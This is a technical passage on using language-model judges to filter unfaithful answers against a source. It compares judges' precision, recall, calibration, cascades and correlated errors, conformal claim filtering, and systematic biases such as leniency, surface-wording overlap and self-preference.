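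### Three judges with the same balanced accuracy

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with models from 2026. They used 2,675 test responses, of which 943 were unfaithful, so unfiltered output has a precision of 64.7%. They compared a general-purpose judge, gpt-6-sol, with five decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The decision models included Perplexity's pplx and TypeSafe's jev. Every judge received the source, the original task and the response, with instructions to flag the response if it made any substantive claim that the source contradicted or could not reasonably support, but not to flag omissions or refusals.

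The near-tie in balanced accuracy between pplx and gpt-6-sol, which make opposite errors, also includes jev. All three are at about 82.6%. Their published error rates convert into these results for a filter:

| Filter | Unfaithful released (of 943) | Faithful withheld (of 1,732) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 943 | 0 | 64.7% | 100% | 0.786 | none |
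| pplx | 297 (31.5%) | 55 (3.2%) | 85.0% | 96.8% | 0.905 | $0.03 |
| jev | 194 (20.6%) | 249 (14.4%) | 88.4% | 85.6% | 0.870 | $0.08 |
| gpt-6-sol | 56 (5.9%) | 499 (28.8%) | 95.7% | 71.2% | 0.816 | $4.10 |

All three models beat unfiltered output on F1, and the cheapest has the highest F1. It costs less than a hundredth as much as gpt-6-sol and answers in about a third of a second instead of two seconds. But gpt-6-sol releases less than a fifth as many unfaithful answers as the cheapest does.

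Which of the two is better depends on the costs of the errors. Compared with pplx, gpt-6-sol stops 241 more unfaithful answers and withholds 444 more faithful ones, so it is the better choice if a false acceptance is more than 1.84 times as harmful as a false rejection. There are also 1.84 faithful answers for each unfaithful one in the test, and this is no coincidence. When two judges have the same balanced accuracy, the stricter one gains as many percentage points on the unfaithful answers as it loses on the faithful ones. If b is the base rate, the stricter judge is therefore worthwhile when

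cost of a false acceptance / cost of a false rejection > b / (1 − b)

With a base rate of 95%, a false acceptance would have to be 19 times as harmful as a false rejection before gpt-6-sol became the better choice, assuming both judges' error rates stayed the same.

Some low-priced decision models make too many errors to be usable. On the same responses, gpt-6-luna withheld about 70% of the faithful ones, for an F1 of 0.46, and clef released about 60% of the unfaithful ones. None of the six models matched the balanced accuracy of the older Llama-2-13B detector, which works out at about 84%. That detector had the advantage of training on responses from the same corpus, so an operator with a few thousand labelled answers may gain more from training a small judge than from choosing among judges without such training.

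### Where the large model is still ahead

The tie between pplx and gpt-6-sol depends on which model wrote the answers. On responses from Llama 2, pplx had a balanced accuracy of 85% and gpt-6-sol 78%. On responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, pplx fell to 54%, barely better than guessing, while gpt-6-sol had 80%. If pplx withheld about 3% of the faithful responses here too, it caught only about a ninth of the unfaithful ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinated less often than the other generators, so this comparison rests on fewer errors, but it still matters a great deal because the models people use now resemble GPT-4 more than Llama 2. Pplx's overall error rates come mostly from the answers of weak generators, so applying the F1 rule from the last section to those rates makes pplx look safer for good generators than it may be. At those rates, pplx raises F1 once about 5% of answers are unfaithful.

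Isolated and subtle errors explain part of the difference:

| Unfaithful responses | Number | Caught by pplx | Caught by jev | Caught by gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One marked error | 590 | 57% | 71% | 91% |
| Two marked errors | 206 | 81% | 90% | 99% |
| Three or more | 147 | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| At least one evident error | 866 | 71% | 82% | 95% |
| Only subtle errors | 77 | 42% | 55% | 78% |

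These catch rates overstate how well a strict judge performs. gpt-6-luna caught 97% of the responses with only subtle errors because it flagged most responses of any kind. The comparison by generator is stronger evidence for the large model, because balanced accuracy also counts the faithful responses that a judge withholds. The results also varied by task. The large model led pplx by ten points on summaries, was level with it on question answering, and trailed it by seven points on prose written from structured data.

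The test may understate what a large model can do, because Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol for a verdict and a probability without an explanation. The cost of running it suggests that it wrote only about 80 tokens per response, assuming that its input was as long as gpt-6-luna's. That leaves little room to check each claim against the source.

A second comparison, *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), allowed some reasoning, at a low setting. It tested jev against fourteen generative models, including GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive. One task came from HaluEval, a benchmark that supplies evidence for each question along with a correct and a hallucinated answer. On 3,000 such answers, jev was right 87.3% of the time and GPT-6 88.4%. Both caught about 80% of the hallucinated answers, and jev was slightly less accurate overall because it rejected more of the correct ones. Across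 all the paper's tasks, jev cost 277 times less than GPT-6. On 400 summaries, where the text to check was longer, jev kept up with GPT-5.4, but neither was very accurate. Jev was right 69.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 69.3%.

Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether the judge can reach a verdict just by reading the text or has to work something out. jev stayed within about two points of GPT-6 when reading was enough, but trailed it by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles, which required working something out. Checking faithfulness is mostly reading, but some claims require calculation. If a source gives a company's revenue for two years and the answer says that revenue rose by 12%, the judge has to do the division. An operator whose answers contain many such claims has more reason to pay for the larger model.

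The two views are also closer than they sound. Perplexity's decision model is a version of Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose language model, further trained to give verdicts (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). It is cheap to run mainly because it is smaller than the leading models and generates no text.

### Whether confidence can set the trade-off

All the results so far use each judge's default verdict. If a judge's confidence scores are informative, an operator can make it stricter or laxer by moving the threshold for accepting an answer. Scores that tend to be lower for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones give the operator better combinations of precision and recall to choose from. To compute the threshold directly from how serious each type of error is, the operator also needs the scores to be calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers given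 a 90% probability of being faithful are faithful.

Liu and colleagues measured calibration by sorting verdicts into ten bins by stated confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy. Across five kinds of hallucination, the average difference was between 8 and 14 points for the decision models jev, pplx, clef and d1, 16 points for gpt-6-sol and 19 for gpt-6-luna. Nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence.

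The confidence scores of the large model, gpt-6-sol, were almost useless for spotting its errors. The model gave a confidence of 0.9 or more to 88% of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69% of its errors. The four better-calibrated decision models made only 10% to 30% of their errors at such high confidence. Moving gpt-6-sol's threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9 could change at most 12% of its verdicts, so an operator who likes its low rate of false acceptances but finds it too strict has little room to relax it this way.

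The decision models' confidence was more reliable for errors against a source than for most of the other four kinds of error. On average, a randomly chosen correct verdict had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time on these responses at every stated confidence between 0.55 and 0.95.

Li and colleagues found a similar contrast on HaluEval, where 45% of jev's errors came with a confidence of at least 0.9, compared with 85% of GPT-6's. When jev was that confident, it was wrong 7% of the time, compared with 41% when it was less confident. Some of these errors are actually mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which makes both judges look more overconfident than they are. On 200 general responses with no source to check, jev's confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong.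 Its confidence averaged 0.91, but it was right about 54% of the time.

Recalibrating a judge can make its probabilities more accurate, but it doesn't improve its ranking of answers. Temperature scaling, a common method, makes all of a judge's probabilities more or less extreme by a single factor fitted to labelled examples. The ranking stays the same, so the available combinations of precision and recall do too. When Li and colleagues fitted a factor for each of three benchmarks, jev's probabilities became better calibrated on new items from HaluEval but worse on the other two, probably because the labelled sets were small.

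Some researchers look for a better signal of confidence than the number a judge reports. Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026), in *VERDI*, found that token probabilities rise above 0.999 when the judge has to answer in a structured format. On three Qwen models, they were higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. VERDI instead uses the reasoning a judge writes as it checks an answer. It measures whether the separate checks agree with the final verdict, how clearly the claims pass or fail, and how well the evidence supports the judge's statements. A simple regression combines the three. On GPT-4.1-mini, the combined score separated right from wrong verdicts with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.91, but on the Qwen models only between 0.56 and 0.70. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Commercial providers seldom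 give access to these activations.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores can be unreliable when an answer contains an unusual but irrelevant cue. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had eight decision models choose the better of two answers. Despite good calibration, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the better answer had an emotional tone.

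With enough labelled answers, an operator can ignore what the scores mean and pick the threshold that gives the fewest serious errors. But unfaithful answers are scarce. If a sample of 100 answers contains 20 unfaithful ones and the filter releases 4 of them, the measured false acceptance rate is 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. Labelling extra answers that the judge rates as doubtful therefore helps, provided the operator corrects for oversampling them.

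### Asking the judge to reason first

Having a judge write out its reasoning before the verdict can also change its strictness. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025) tested this in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, using questions whose answers are lists, such as crime novels set in Japan. A verifier received the question, one proposed item and the documents about it, and decided whether the item belonged on the list. The basic version quoted evidence for and against the item in a structured record, added a short justification and gave a verdict. A second version wrote free-form notes before doing this.

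They tried both forms on 371 proposed items. The wrong items were a model's real mistakes from earlier runs, so they were fairly hard to reject.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, basic | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, notes first | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, basic | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, notes first | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

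The notes made both models stricter but did not improve their F1. Based on the published figures, about 61% of the items were correct, and the notes lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's false acceptance rate from roughly 26% to 14% while raising its false rejection rate from 11% to 19%. Accepting every item would have given an F1 of about 0.76, so the verifier was worth using with or without the notes. On a second set of 453 items from simpler questions, the notes raised precision from 0.75 to 0.79 and lowered recall only from 0.89 to 0.87, a slight improvement overall.

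The same change had a much larger effect when the verifier checked all 40 documents returned by a search for each question. Only a few of the 40 were usually correct, so a lenient verifier let in many wrong ones. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, writing notes first raised precision from 0.47 to 0.84 and lowered recall from 0.92 to 0.79, and average F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.74. Strictness helps when most candidates are wrong, as the base-rate calculation would predict.

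A better prompt for the original answer helped more than the verifier did. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, asking for evidence and reasoning with each item raised F1 from 0.67 to 0.81, and checking the items afterwards raised it only to 0.83. The check increased recall as well as precision because the verifier also reviewed items that the first model had considered and rejected, and restored some of them. An ordinary filter can only remove items, so it cannot increase recall. The test set had only 100 questions, and Scales and colleagues warn that they may have fitted their prompts to it to some extent, so differences of one or two points mean little.

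### Passing doubtful answers to a second judge

In a cascade, a first judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a second judge. The second judge runs only on those cases, so it can be much more expensive than the first.

Liu and colleagues built cascades entirely from decision models. To detect errors against a source, pplx judged every response, and jev then rejudged the 20% with the lowest confidence scores. Balanced accuracy rose from 82.7% for pplx alone to 84.6%, which was also about two points above gpt-6-sol, at 1.25% of gpt-6-sol's cost. This was the best result from 36 settings. When they chose the setting on four fifths of the responses and tested it on the rest, the cascade reached 84.2%, still clearly better than pplx alone, but its lead over gpt-6-sol could have been due to chance. They also used all the responses to pick the models and their order,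 so even this smaller gain is probably a little optimistic.

A majority vote of three judges did worse than pplx alone on these responses. The third judge, d1, had a balanced accuracy of only 76%, and a majority vote lets two weaker judges overrule the strongest even when it is confident and right. Calling the third judge only when the other two disagree gives the same verdicts for about half the cost. In the best cascade, no response reached d1.

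Li and colleagues instead passed jev's doubtful cases to GPT-6. On HaluEval, with a confidence threshold of 0.9, this cascade sent 17% of the answers to GPT-6 and achieved 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy at a fifth of the cost. On pairs of answers where the judge had to pick the better one, a similar cascade was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. In a live test on two new, harder sets of pairs, it matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

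The threshold for passing cases on has to come from labelled examples of the operator's own task. Li and colleagues run both judges on about 100 such examples and record, for each one, whether the cascade did better than the large model (+1), the same (0) or worse (−1). If d is the average of these scores, s their standard deviation and n their number, they choose the cheapest threshold for which

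d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the cascade's accuracy relative to the large model's, so the rule allows a loss of at most two percentage points. This rule carries about a 5% risk of losing more than two points on new cases, compared with 45% when using the plain average d. In one of their earlier cascades, a threshold chosen by the plain average on 96 pairs lost 4.8 points on the harder of two benchmarks, which supplied only 32 of the pairs.

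*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) adds a statistical guarantee. The user chooses a level of agreement with human judgment, and the method sets each judge's confidence threshold so that its verdicts meet that level. If even the strongest judge's confidence falls below its threshold, the method gives no verdict. On a set of comparisons between chatbot answers where GPT-4's agreement with people almost never reached 80%, the cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement and gave a verdict on almost 80% of cases, even with the much cheaper Mistral-7B among its judges. A faithfulness filter could use the same method, but the operator would have to decide what to do with answers that get no verdict.

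### Why more judges add less than expected

A cascade can correct an error only if the second judge gets that case right. Rao and Callison-Burch examined jev's most confident errors on several rubric-based tasks, such as grading essays and rating chatbot replies. Other language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades that started with jev beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that cascades are mainly a way to save money.

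The two judges shared almost as many errors on RAGTruth as they could have, although the overlap looks smaller at first. Liu and colleagues report that pplx and gpt-6-sol were both wrong on only 4% of the responses, or about 104, and that these made up 13% of all the responses that either judge got wrong. But the judges mostly err in opposite directions: pplx releases unfaithful responses, and gpt-6-sol withholds faithful ones. Because gpt-6-sol released only 56 unfaithful responses and pplx withheld only 55 faithful ones, they could have shared at most 111 errors. They would have shared about 34 if their errors had been independent within the faithful responses and within the unfaithful ones.

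pplx approved nearly every unfaithful response that gpt-6-sol approved, and gpt-6-sol withheld nearly every faithful response that pplx withheld. The two therefore behave much like a single judge with two different thresholds. Releasing an answer only when both approve gives almost the same result as using gpt-6-sol alone, and releasing it when either approves gives almost the same result as using pplx alone. Having a person review the responses they disagreed on (about 700, or 26%) is more useful. If the person judged all of those correctly, only the 104 shared errors would remain, and precision and recall would both be about 97%. Some of the 104 may be labeling mistakes.

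Panels of judges have the same problem. Suppose three judges are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 6% of the time. If they always make the same errors, it is still wrong 15% of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) expresses the loss as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

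effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The study's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. By the same formula, adding more judges with that correlation could never bring the equivalent above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, although independent judges would almost never all be wrong at once. In about half of these errors, the judges found a contradiction where the labels recorded none, which in a faithfulness filter would be a false rejection.

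Choosing varied judges helps somewhat. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the shared errors, and ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones.

Asking one model several times adds the least. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, drew repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on a test of which of two answers follows an instruction better. The errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would have. These panels compared answers or assigned labels on other tasks, so the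 exact correlations may not hold for faithfulness, but the overlap between pplx and gpt-6-sol suggests that the problem is no smaller there.

### Removing claims with a statistical guarantee

The methods so far release or withhold a whole answer. Conformal filtering, the method that Chen and colleagues tested, removes only the doubtful claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced it for checking whether claims are true, but it works in the same way for checking whether a source supports them:

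1. A model splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a score, with higher scores for claims more likely to be supported.
2. People label the claims in a set of past answers as supported or unsupported.
3. For each labelled answer, the method finds the lowest safe threshold, which lies just above the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim. If the answer has no unsupported claims, any threshold is safe.
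4. It sorts these safe thresholds and picks one high enough for the target. With n labelled answers and a target of 1 − α, it takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In a new answer, it drops every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and a model joins the remaining claims into a text.

Suppose an answer says that the Forth Bridge "opened in March 1890, three months late, and carries trains", and the date scores 0.97, the trains 0.85 and the invented delay 0.70. Any threshold above 0.70 is safe for this answer because it removes the delay. With 19 labelled answers and a target of 90%, the method uses the 18th-lowest of their safe thresholds. If that is 0.90, the filter removes the delay but also the trains, which the passage supports. The threshold is this high because other answers contained unsupported claims with higher scores.

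If the new answer comes from the same source as the 19 labelled ones, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall at any of the 20 positions in the combined order. There is therefore an 18 in 20 chance, or 90%, that it is no higher than the 18th-lowest labelled threshold, in which case the filter removes every unsupported claim. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor, though poor scores make the method remove more text. Stricter targets need more labelled answers, with at least 99 for a target of 99%.

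This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new answers is equally likely. A new generator, a new document collection or a change in what users ask can break it. The guarantee is also an average over many sets of labelled answers and many new answers, so it doesn't apply to a particular answer or to a subgroup such as questions on rare diseases. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 labelled answers in half, set the threshold on one half and tested it on the other. The share of fully correct answers was close to the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about 9 percentage points. The guarantee also covers only the claims themselves, so it assumes that the model that joins them adds nothing new.

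How much text the filter removes depends on the confidence scores. Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write biographies, answers to search queries and solutions to math problems from memory. The score that worked best was how often a claim reappeared when GPT-4 answered the same question five more times.

| Task | Change in fully correct answers | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | from about 25% to about 80% | about half |
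| Search queries | up about 15 points | about a quarter |
| Mathematics | up about 15 points | about a tenth |

Most biographies lost about half of their claims, so the method did not reach its target by removing every claim from the difficult ones. One biography of a Canadian journalist lost his date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the claims about his newspaper career and his teaching. A reader would probably prefer that shortened biography to "I don't know". If an answer contains only one claim, such as a date or a dose, removing the claim withholds the answer.

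Tests in 2026 on retrieval-based answers show a less favourable trade-off. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* applied the method to answers that draw on several rounds of search. Raising the target generally left fewer claims, and sometimes none. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) applied it to agents that decide what to search for next. With stricter targets, fewer answers had any claims left, but those that did were more often fully supported.

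Empty answers weaken the guarantee because they count as successes. Suppose the target is 90% and the filter empties 40 of 100 answers. The target allows 10 answers with an unsupported claim, and all 10 would be among the 60 non-empty ones, so only 50 of those 60 (83%) have to be fully supported. Chen and colleagues point out that vague answers also pass. An operator who uses conformal filtering should therefore measure the share of non-empty answers that are fully supported and how many supported claims the filter removes. Both measurements need fresh labels whenever the generator or the documents change, because the old threshold's guarantee no longer holds.

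## Errors that judges make systematically

The mistakes of pplx and gpt-6-sol overlap, which suggests that many judge errors are not random. If a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects answers at random and equally often, the errors average out, and its estimate of the share of faithful answers gets closer to the truth as it checks more of them. Systematic errors, such as accepting most invented claims that sound like the source, do not average out. Checking ten times as many answers then gives the same wrong estimate with a narrower margin of error.

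*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang et al., 2026) distinguishes biases from errors of judgement. A judge is biased if its verdict on answers of equal quality changes with something irrelevant, such as length or tone. It makes an error of judgement if it misses a false statement because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to spot it. In a filter, errors of judgement can be systematic too, since a judge that can't calculate percentages will keep missing wrong ones.

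### Leniency

Many judges are much better at recognising good answers than bad ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured this on programming feedback, not on faithfulness to a source. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty student programs, and the same fourteen judged whether each piece was valid. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges approved more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid.

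Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted 96% of valid feedback and caught 25% of invalid feedback would agree with the experts 91% of the time. Filtering with this judge would raise precision only from 92.5% to 94.0%. It would also lower F1, because the judge would reject 4% of valid feedback. To raise F1, that rate would have to be below 1.9%, which is the share of feedback that is invalid (7.5%) times the share of invalid feedback caught (25%).

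Google advises auditing judges with measures that correct for chance agreement, according to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). One such measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, given how often each approves. The judge that agrees with the experts 91% of the time has a kappa of only about 0.24.

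Jain and colleagues tried to reduce leniency by letting any four of the fourteen judges veto an item. This panel caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still approved 95.5% of the valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% but approved only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

Judges of faithfulness often err in the same direction, though less severely. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested two GPT models and three MiniCheck models on LLM-AggreFact, which it divided into 14 datasets. On nine of these, the share of unsupported claims the judges caught was more than 10 percentage points below the share of supported claims they passed. But the pattern varied with the judge and the dataset. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B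 had the same balanced accuracy with the two rates nearly reversed.

Some judges are clearly too strict, such as gpt-6-sol on RAGTruth and GPT-5 with the second FACTS prompt. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers to legal questions with official answers. It rejected 15% of the answers that people considered correct and accepted 3% of the incorrect ones. Some of the wrongly rejected answers were correct but less specific than the official answer. An operator therefore can't assume that a new judge will be lenient, and has to measure both error rates on the task it will be used for.

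### Wording that resembles the source

A judge can also mistake similar wording for support. Godbole and Jia measured this similarity as the share of a claim's adjacent word pairs that also occur in the document. The claim "The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1980" has the wrong year but shares six of its seven word pairs with the passage about the bridge, while the faithful claim "The crossing dates from 1890" shares none.

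All five judges were more likely to accept an unsupported claim when its wording was close to the document's, and to reject a supported claim when its wording was very different. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the closest wording. A filter with this bias lets through copied text with small errors, such as the wrong range of weeks in the ultrasound example, and withholds good paraphrases.

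*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) found the same two errors in a judge that rated how well models interpreted people's statements. The judge gave low faithfulness scores to sound inferences because the speaker had not explicitly stated them, and gave top scores to responses that repeated the topic without interpreting it. Human raters disagreed in both cases. An operator who wants only what the source plainly states might accept the low scores for inferences, but not the missed errors in copied text. Godbole and Jia recommend checking a judge by hand on examples with high, medium and low overlap, but they did not test a way to remove the bias.

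### Long sources and scattered evidence

Entailment models with a short reading limit split a long document into chunks, so a claim that draws on two chunks can fail, as can one that draws on two passages. To isolate this effect, Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on the same documents in 500-token chunks. It accepted 6% fewer claims on average with chunks. Among claims whose word pairs did not all occur in one chunk, more than 10% changed from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Fewer than 5% changed the other way.

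Splitting the document into chunks made the judge catch more unsupported claims but also reject more supported ones, especially those that drew on distant parts of the document. A judge that can read the whole document could avoid this, though it might still fail to combine the facts correctly.

Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, tested judges with longer reading limits. Their benchmark, ContextualJudgeBench, contains 2,000 pairs of responses based on a source. A judge sees each pair twice, in both orders, and must choose the better response both times, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows some of the results, in percent:

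| Judge | More faithful answer to a question | More faithful summary | Answer over an unnecessary refusal | Refusal over an invented answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 84.4 | 59.2 | 96.0 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.0 | 50.4 | 92.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 68.0 | 50.8 | 64.0 | 52.0 |
| Ragas | 78.8 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 60.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 83.2 | 70.4 | 93.6 | 20.4 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. MiniCheck, the small specialized model, beat all the general-purpose models on summaries and nearly matched o1 on answers to questions.

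All five judges did worse on summaries than on answers to questions. This may be partly because the summaries had longer sources, averaging 1,754 tokens compared with 414 for the questions. Natural errors may also be harder to spot. The errors in the summaries were ones that models had made naturally and people had marked, while many of the unfaithful answers to questions contained errors that a model had added on purpose.

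Xu and colleagues also grouped the pairs by length and averaged the results of six strong judges. The judges were right 57% of the time when the source and responses were both in the shortest group, and 21% when both were in the longest. But this average includes pairs that test whether a judge prefers the more concise response. The responses in those pairs are often long, and judges do badly on them because they tend to favour longer responses. When the responses were very short, the judges did slightly better with the longest sources than with the shortest. The results are therefore stronger evidence that long responses make judging harder than that long sources do.

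### Admissions of ignorance

When the source doesn't answer the question, a faithful system should say so. ContextualJudgeBench has 250 pairs in which one response does this and the other invents an answer. o1 consistently preferred the response that admitted the gap in fewer than half of these pairs (right-hand column of the table), although it almost always rejected an unnecessary refusal. Xu and colleagues suggest that judges favour responses with concrete content. This preference would be a problem for a system that generates several responses and keeps the one the judge rates best, because the judge could discard the only faithful one.

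A judge that checks claims separately can reject an honest admission for a different reason. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) studied three-part questions where the supplied text covered only some of the parts. For example, a student asks whether a foreign degree qualifies for admission, what English score is required and whether a 70% average is enough. If the text covers only the first two, a good response answers those and says that it can't answer the third.

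Mohammadi scored 20 responses with Ragas, which counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement because the context doesn't state it. Ragas also counted practical advice and sums based on the supplied figures as unsupported. Every response scored below 1, so a filter that required a perfect score would have withheld all 20, including five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims. No threshold separated the good responses from the bad ones.

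A judge with instructions written for this task agreed with Mohammadi on 19 of the 20. It gave a separate verdict on each part of the question and accepted silence or "I don't know" when the text didn't cover that part. The prompts from Jacovi and colleagues also have a label for sentences that need no support. This label could avoid the problem if the judge applied it to admissions of ignorance.

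### When a different judge changes the result

The main test in the same pilot had 30 cases, made from five scenarios and six combinations of covered parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered each case five times. Without an instruction to answer only from the text, Haiku made unsupported claims about 71% of the uncovered parts and Llama about 90%. Adding that instruction, in one sentence, reduced the rates to 0% and 6%. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge that produced these figures.

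Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same responses. The table gives the results without the extra sentence:

| Measure | Judge | Haiku's responses | Llama's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts handled correctly | Haiku | 54% | 44% |
| Parts handled correctly | Sonnet | 30% | 32% |
| Covered parts with an added unsupported claim | Haiku | 25% | 26% |
| Covered parts with an added unsupported claim | Sonnet | 56% | 41% |

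With Haiku as the judge, Haiku's responses scored 10 points higher than the other model's (95% interval: 1 to 19). With Sonnet as the judge, the difference disappeared. Haiku had graded both models leniently, especially itself. This could be due to self-preference or to differences in how the two models write, and the pilot can't separate these explanations.

The pilot is small, and the only human labels come from Mohammadi, who also wrote the grading rules. Sonnet's judgments matched those labels on 22 of 30 parts and Haiku's on 20, a small difference. Some of Haiku's errors were missed overstatements. In one case, many job sites prohibit bots according to the source, but the response gave an unqualified "no" to the question of whether bots were allowed.

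### Preference for a judge's own answers

To measure self-preference, it isn't enough to show that a judge gives its own answers high scores, because the answers may be good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, therefore compared the judges' scores with human ratings. Nine models each answered 596 prompts and then scored all 5,364 answers. Three people also rated each answer on six qualities, one of which was faithfulness. The researchers fitted a regression that, in simplified form, is

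judge's score = constant + β × human score + γ, if the judge wrote the answer, + λ, if a related model wrote it

Here β measures how closely the judge's scores follow human ratings, γ its bias toward its own answers, and λ its bias toward answers from the same model family. Suppose the constant is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and an unrelated model's answer 0.40.

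Across all six qualities, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured related models. The bias was about 0.02 on scores that mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about as much, so the bias is enough to change the order of two close competitors on a leaderboard.

Most GPT, Claude and Mistral judges showed little or no self-preference when scoring faithfulness. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, while Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low. People found the models almost equally faithful. If each model filtered its own answers, Mistral Large would probably release a few more unfaithful ones, and Llama 3 8B would probably withhold more faithful ones. A bias of 0.02 would change a verdict only if the score was close to the threshold.

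Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest subtracting the estimated bias from the judge's scores when human ratings are available, and using a panel of judges from different model families when they are not. Their bias estimates depend on sound human ratings, but the three raters did not agree well once chance agreement was removed.

### The judge's own knowledge

A faithfulness judge should compare the answer with the source even if the source is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler version of this task. Each judge saw a question, a short reference answer and an answer to grade, and had to decide whether the graded answer matched the reference. The researchers then replaced the correct reference with a false one and wrote an answer to match it. The judges graded both answers against both references, so half of the pairs matched.

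Most judges were right more than 95% of the time when given the correct references. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy fell when a false reference replaced the correct one. The replacement was either random (taken from another question) or plausible (a believable wrong answer).

| Judge | Science questions, random | Science questions, plausible | Questions from PopQA, random |
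|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 13.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |

Most of the fall in accuracy came from false rejections, as the judges often marked an answer wrong although it plainly matched the reference. To check whether the judges' own knowledge was the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the false reference. The fall in accuracy almost disappeared. The fall was also larger when the false reference named a famous person, and smaller for facts that change quickly.

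Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the reference reduced its drop on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points with random replacements but reduced it to 17.8 with plausible ones. GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did much better than GPT-4o, so changing the model may help more than changing the prompt.

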